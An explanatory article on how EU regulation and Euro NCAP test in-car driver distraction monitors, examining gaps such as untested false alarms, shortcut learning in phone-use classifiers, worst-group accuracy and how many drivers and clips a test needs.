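New cars in the European Union must now have equipment that warns a distracted driver, and a laboratory tests the equipment before authorities approve the car model. The test concerns where the driver looks, so a car can pass even if its software mistakes a driver scratching an ear for one making a phone call.

### The EU test: 14 places to look

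The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) sets the requirement, which has applied to new types of cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2024. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On*, it has covered all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, and manufacturers may choose the technology and need not use a driver-facing camera. A UN regulation based on the EU rule followed in March 2026, as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

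The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to track the driver's gaze and give a warning when it stays too long in a region that lies more than 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen and windows. A UK Government memorandum explains that a driver looking there would be looking at something distracting, such as a handheld phone, but the system does not have to detect the phone itself. The time limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and 6 seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h.

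The test needs only one driver, who has no beard and wears no glasses, hat or mask unless the manufacturer agrees to a harder test. The driver looks at a point in each of up to 14 zones, including both knees, the lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. Testing each point in two speed ranges takes up to 28 looks, or 56 if the laboratory has to test by day and by night. If the system doesn't give a warning in time, the laboratory repeats that look up to twice, with a different distracting action each time. If the system misses both repeats for even one point, it fails the test.

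In the official tests, only missed warnings count against a system. The annexes instruct manufacturers to minimise false positives in real driving, but they set no limit and include no test for them. A system that warned constantly could not pass, because it must judge the driver attentive for 15 seconds before each look. A system that gave the required warnings but also warned whenever the driver touched their head could pass, since the test driver has no reason to make that gesture.

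Manufacturers must separately submit evidence from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers. They have to report how many people took part, but the annexes set no minimum.

The European Commission limited the rule to long visual distraction because it considered the technology relatively immature. By July 2027, it plans to adopt requirements that reflect progress on intermittent and cognitive distraction and on body movements such as looking to the rear. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) had complained that a draft of the rule was too lenient. A separate regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), covers drowsiness.

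### Phone use without a phone at the ear

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, tests a wider range of behaviour. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers up to 25 points for driver monitoring:

| What the system should detect | Definition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 5 |
| Short distraction | Repeated looks away, usually 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds | 5 |
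| Phone use | Repeated looks towards a phone | 5 |
| Impairment | Drowsiness (2 points) or another cause, such as alcohol (2 points) | 4 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | For example, eyes closed for at least 6 seconds | 2 |

Euro NCAP's tests for phone use place the phone on the driver's knee, in the lap, on the dashboard or in the hand near the steering wheel, but never at the ear. A handheld call made while watching the road therefore doesn't count as phone use under Euro NCAP's definition.

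A system could probably earn these points without recognising phones, by treating repeated glances at the lap as phone use. That shortcut does little harm in a distraction warning, because looking at an empty lap for ten seconds is also dangerous. The shortcut would matter if the system recorded phone use against the driver, as Amazon's van cameras do.

Euro NCAP tests for one possible shortcut in gaze tracking. It distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that relied on head position would detect the owl movements and miss the lizard ones. The lizard movements work like the conflict videos, since the head position suggests attention while the eyes are elsewhere. The listed tests do not include the opposite conflict, in which the driver's head is turned but the eyes remain on the road.

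The protocol treats everyday behaviour as something that might disturb the monitoring system. The system must keep working while the driver talks. The protocol sets no performance requirement for eating, smoking, laughing, singing, sneezing or rubbing an eye, but the manufacturer must describe any effect these have on the system. These parts of the protocol don't test whether the software mistakes such behaviour for something else.

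| Driver's behaviour | EU laboratory test | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a phone in the lap | Warning required | Warning earns points |
| Phone at the ear, eyes on the road | No test | No test |
| Empty hand at the ear, eyes on the road | No test | No test |
| Eating | No test | Effect described by the manufacturer |
| Rubbing an eye | No test | Effect described by the manufacturer |

Neither test therefore covers an action classifier that labels phone calls from hand and arm movements. The EU annexes allow a manufacturer to add warnings based on other inputs, and require it to list the system's inputs for the approval authority. But the laboratory would not measure how many calls such a classifier misses, or how many times it mistakes scratching for a call.

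### What ten people and an average can hide

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes how laboratories check a manufacturer's claims. For warnings about looks unrelated to driving, Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the places where the manufacturer claims the system works. The driver wears a randomly chosen accessory in each test: a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask. The procedure does not specify how many drivers to use.

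An additional drive on public roads comes closest to a test for false alarms. The test driver notes irrelevant warnings by hand, such as a distraction alert given while the driver is looking at the road. Euro NCAP may withhold points if the problem is serious, but it sets no numerical limit.

Most of the evidence about how a system performs on different people comes from its manufacturer. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests testing detection on about ten people, with ten clips for each place they look and 43 for each behaviour, such as eating or eye scratching. It also suggests at most one false alert every 20 hours for each of the three kinds of distraction. These figures are indicative, not pass marks.

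Even after their improvements, Ahsani and Khalaj's system raised 18 false alerts an hour, 360 times the rate Euro NCAP considers reasonable. The comparison is rough, since their system distinguishes 17 activities instead of tracking gaze, but it suggests that an action classifier might be far from reaching that rate.

The guidance averages detection rates across people and places. For long looks in which the driver's head turns towards something unrelated to driving, it suggests an average of 80% over five places. A system that always detected looks at four of them but never at the passenger footwell would reach that average. The protocol awards points only if the system covers all five places, but if the laboratory tested three chosen at random, it would leave out the footwell 40% of the time.

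### Four cells instead of one score

A test for the phone-call shortcut needs clips of drivers with and without a raised hand, both during calls and outside them, which gives four groups, or cells. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 clips of natural behaviour, half recorded during calls, and every call with a raised hand is handheld. The task is to detect handheld phone use, and the model follows the rule "raised hand means phone".

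| Hand at the ear? | Call? | Correct answer | Model's answer | Natural clips | Balanced clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Handheld use | Handheld use | 475 | 250 |
| Yes | No | No handheld use | Handheld use | 25 | 250 |
| No | Yes, hands-free | No handheld use | No handheld use | 25 | 250 |
| No | No | No handheld use | No handheld use | 475 | 250 |

The rule is right for 475 + 25 + 475 = 975 of the 1,000 natural clips, so the model scores 97.5% even though it misclassifies every empty hand at the ear. With 250 clips in each cell, it still fails only on empty hands at the ear, but its score falls to 75%.

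The target has to be defined precisely. If the task were to detect any call, the rule would also be wrong for every hands-free call, and its scores would be 95% on the natural clips and 50% on the balanced ones, even though the model had not changed.

Even a balanced average does not show which cue a model relies on. Suppose the phone is in a visible holder during hands-free calls and out of view whenever there is no call. A model that treats any visible phone as handheld use would fail every hands-free clip and pass the rest. It would also score 75%, like the model that relies on movement. Only the results for each cell show which model relies on which cue.

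Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst:

A_worst = min_g (c_g / n_g)

Here n_g is the number of clips in cell g, and c_g is the number of those the model labels correctly. Both shortcut models have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

A model that labels 92% of the clips in every cell correctly would have 92% accuracy on the natural clips, on the balanced clips and in the worst group. The raised-hand model has 97.5% accuracy on the natural clips, so a developer who chose between the two by average accuracy on those clips would choose the shortcut. But its accuracy is only 75% on the balanced clips and 0% in the worst group.

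The measure can detect failures only in groups that someone has defined. If all the empty-handed drivers in the test scratch an ear, it doesn't show how the model handles drivers who rest their head on a hand. It also doesn't give the share of alarms that would be wrong in traffic, because that depends on how common calls are.

The lowest cell score is also sensitive to chance when cells are small. Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate in all four cells, and each cell has 25 independent clips. The chance that at least one cell scores 84% or lower is about 66%. A poor result in one small cell is therefore a reason to collect more clips before concluding that the model is weak there.

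### Three hundred clips, from how many people?

If a model has an error rate e, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n. To rule out an error rate of e or more with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3 / e

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e. If a model makes no errors in n trials, its error rate is therefore below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that a model mistakes fewer than 1% of empty hands for calls, testers need about 300 clips of empty hands, and the model must label all of them correctly. If it makes one error, they need about 470.

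The 25 empty-hand clips in the natural test set are too few to show this. Even if the model labelled all of them correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 11%. With 250 clips and no errors, the upper limit would be about 1.2%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and clips of the same driver are not independent. If a model mistakes one driver's way of leaning on an elbow for a call, it will probably do so again in the next clip. A common correction estimates how many independent clips a test is worth:

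n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of clips per driver, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster by driver. It is 0 if the model's results on clips of the same driver are no more alike than its results on clips of different drivers, and 1 if the model always gets either all or none of a driver's clips right. Suppose ten drivers supply 30 clips each, and ρ is 0.5. The 300 clips are then equivalent to only 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19 independent clips. If the model makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 15%, compared with 1% for 300 independent clips. Filming 300 drivers once each would avoid the problem, as long as none of them appear in the training data.

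By the same reasoning, a test with one driver establishes little about other drivers. A system that failed for half of all drivers would still have an even chance of working for a randomly chosen test driver. One success rules out only failure rates above 95%, so the EU test depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence about other drivers.

In tests for false alerts during natural driving, each hour of driving counts as a trial. A system that gave no false alerts in 60 hours would have a rate below about 0.05 per hour, the value Euro NCAP suggests. Sixty hours is also the shortest total in Euro NCAP's guidance, split equally between day and night. But three people could cover all the ages, heights and skin tones that the guidance lists for these drives, so the result might not apply to many other drivers.

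### When no model passes

An average lets a model make up for a failure in one condition with good results in others. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, proposes a benchmark for driver monitoring that does not allow this. Each model has to pass a set of gates:

z = g_par × g_lat × g_safe

Each g is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure makes z 0. The first gate checks that the version running on the target computer gives the same outputs as the original. The second checks that this version processes a pair of eye images within 33.3 milliseconds in at least 95% of runs, fast enough for 30 pairs a second.

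The third concerns errors in difficult conditions. Florez-Zela altered the test images in 21 ways, using noise, changes in brightness and motion blur. In every condition, a model had to recognise at least half of the open eyes and at least half of the blinks. That is a low standard, and Florez-Zela describes it as a way to compare models, not as a safety certificate.

None of the six models passed. Two were fast enough but failed the third gate, and the other four were too slow and also failed it. All six had done well on ordinary test images of new people from the dataset they were trained on, with F1 scores between 0.957 and 0.979. Without further training, they scored between 0.207 and 0.777 on a second dataset recorded in more natural conditions. Part of that drop may come from the labels, since the first dataset marks closed eyes and the second marks blinks.

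The second dataset also shows why each kind of error needs its own limit. Only 4,557 of its 107,350 frames show a blink, so a model that always answered "open" would be right 95.8% of the time and miss every blink. The 25 empty hands among 1,000 clips pose the same problem.

Florez-Zela's models judge whether an eye is open rather than recognise actions, but the gates would transfer easily to the four-cell test. A developer could require at least 95% accuracy in each cell, both by day and by night. Florez-Zela also calculates uncertainty by resampling participants instead of images, which accounts for the similarity between images of the same person.

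The EU test already works this way, because one failed gaze point fails the system. Euro NCAP requires a system to cover every listed place within a category, but it adds points across categories. A car can therefore score zero for phone use and still get the other 20 monitoring points.

### Scratching on request

Collecting 250 clips for the empty-hand cell probably means asking people to scratch themselves. Someone who scratches an ear on request may raise the hand higher, hold it there longer or make the same movement each time. A natural scratch may last half a second and happen while the driver is steering or talking. A model could pass on the staged gestures and fail on the natural ones, or the reverse.

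The objection casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. A model that labels an obvious, empty-handed scratch as a phone call has confused the two, whether or not the scratch was spontaneous. But a model that labels all the staged scratches correctly may have learned how people scratch when a researcher asks them to, especially if its training data contained similar performances.

Under Euro NCAP's guidance, manufacturers measure detection on short clips of scripted behaviour and false alerts on long, unscripted drives. But they review only the system's detections from those drives. The share of harmless gestures that trigger an alert therefore stays unknown, as it does with MONOcam because of the photos it deletes.

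To measure that share, researchers would have to find every time a driver's hand approached their head, whether or not the system reacted. If drivers did this twice an hour without holding a phone, recording 300 natural gestures would take about 150 hours of driving. That is within the 60 to 200 hours the guidance already suggests, although the footage would have to come from far more than three people.
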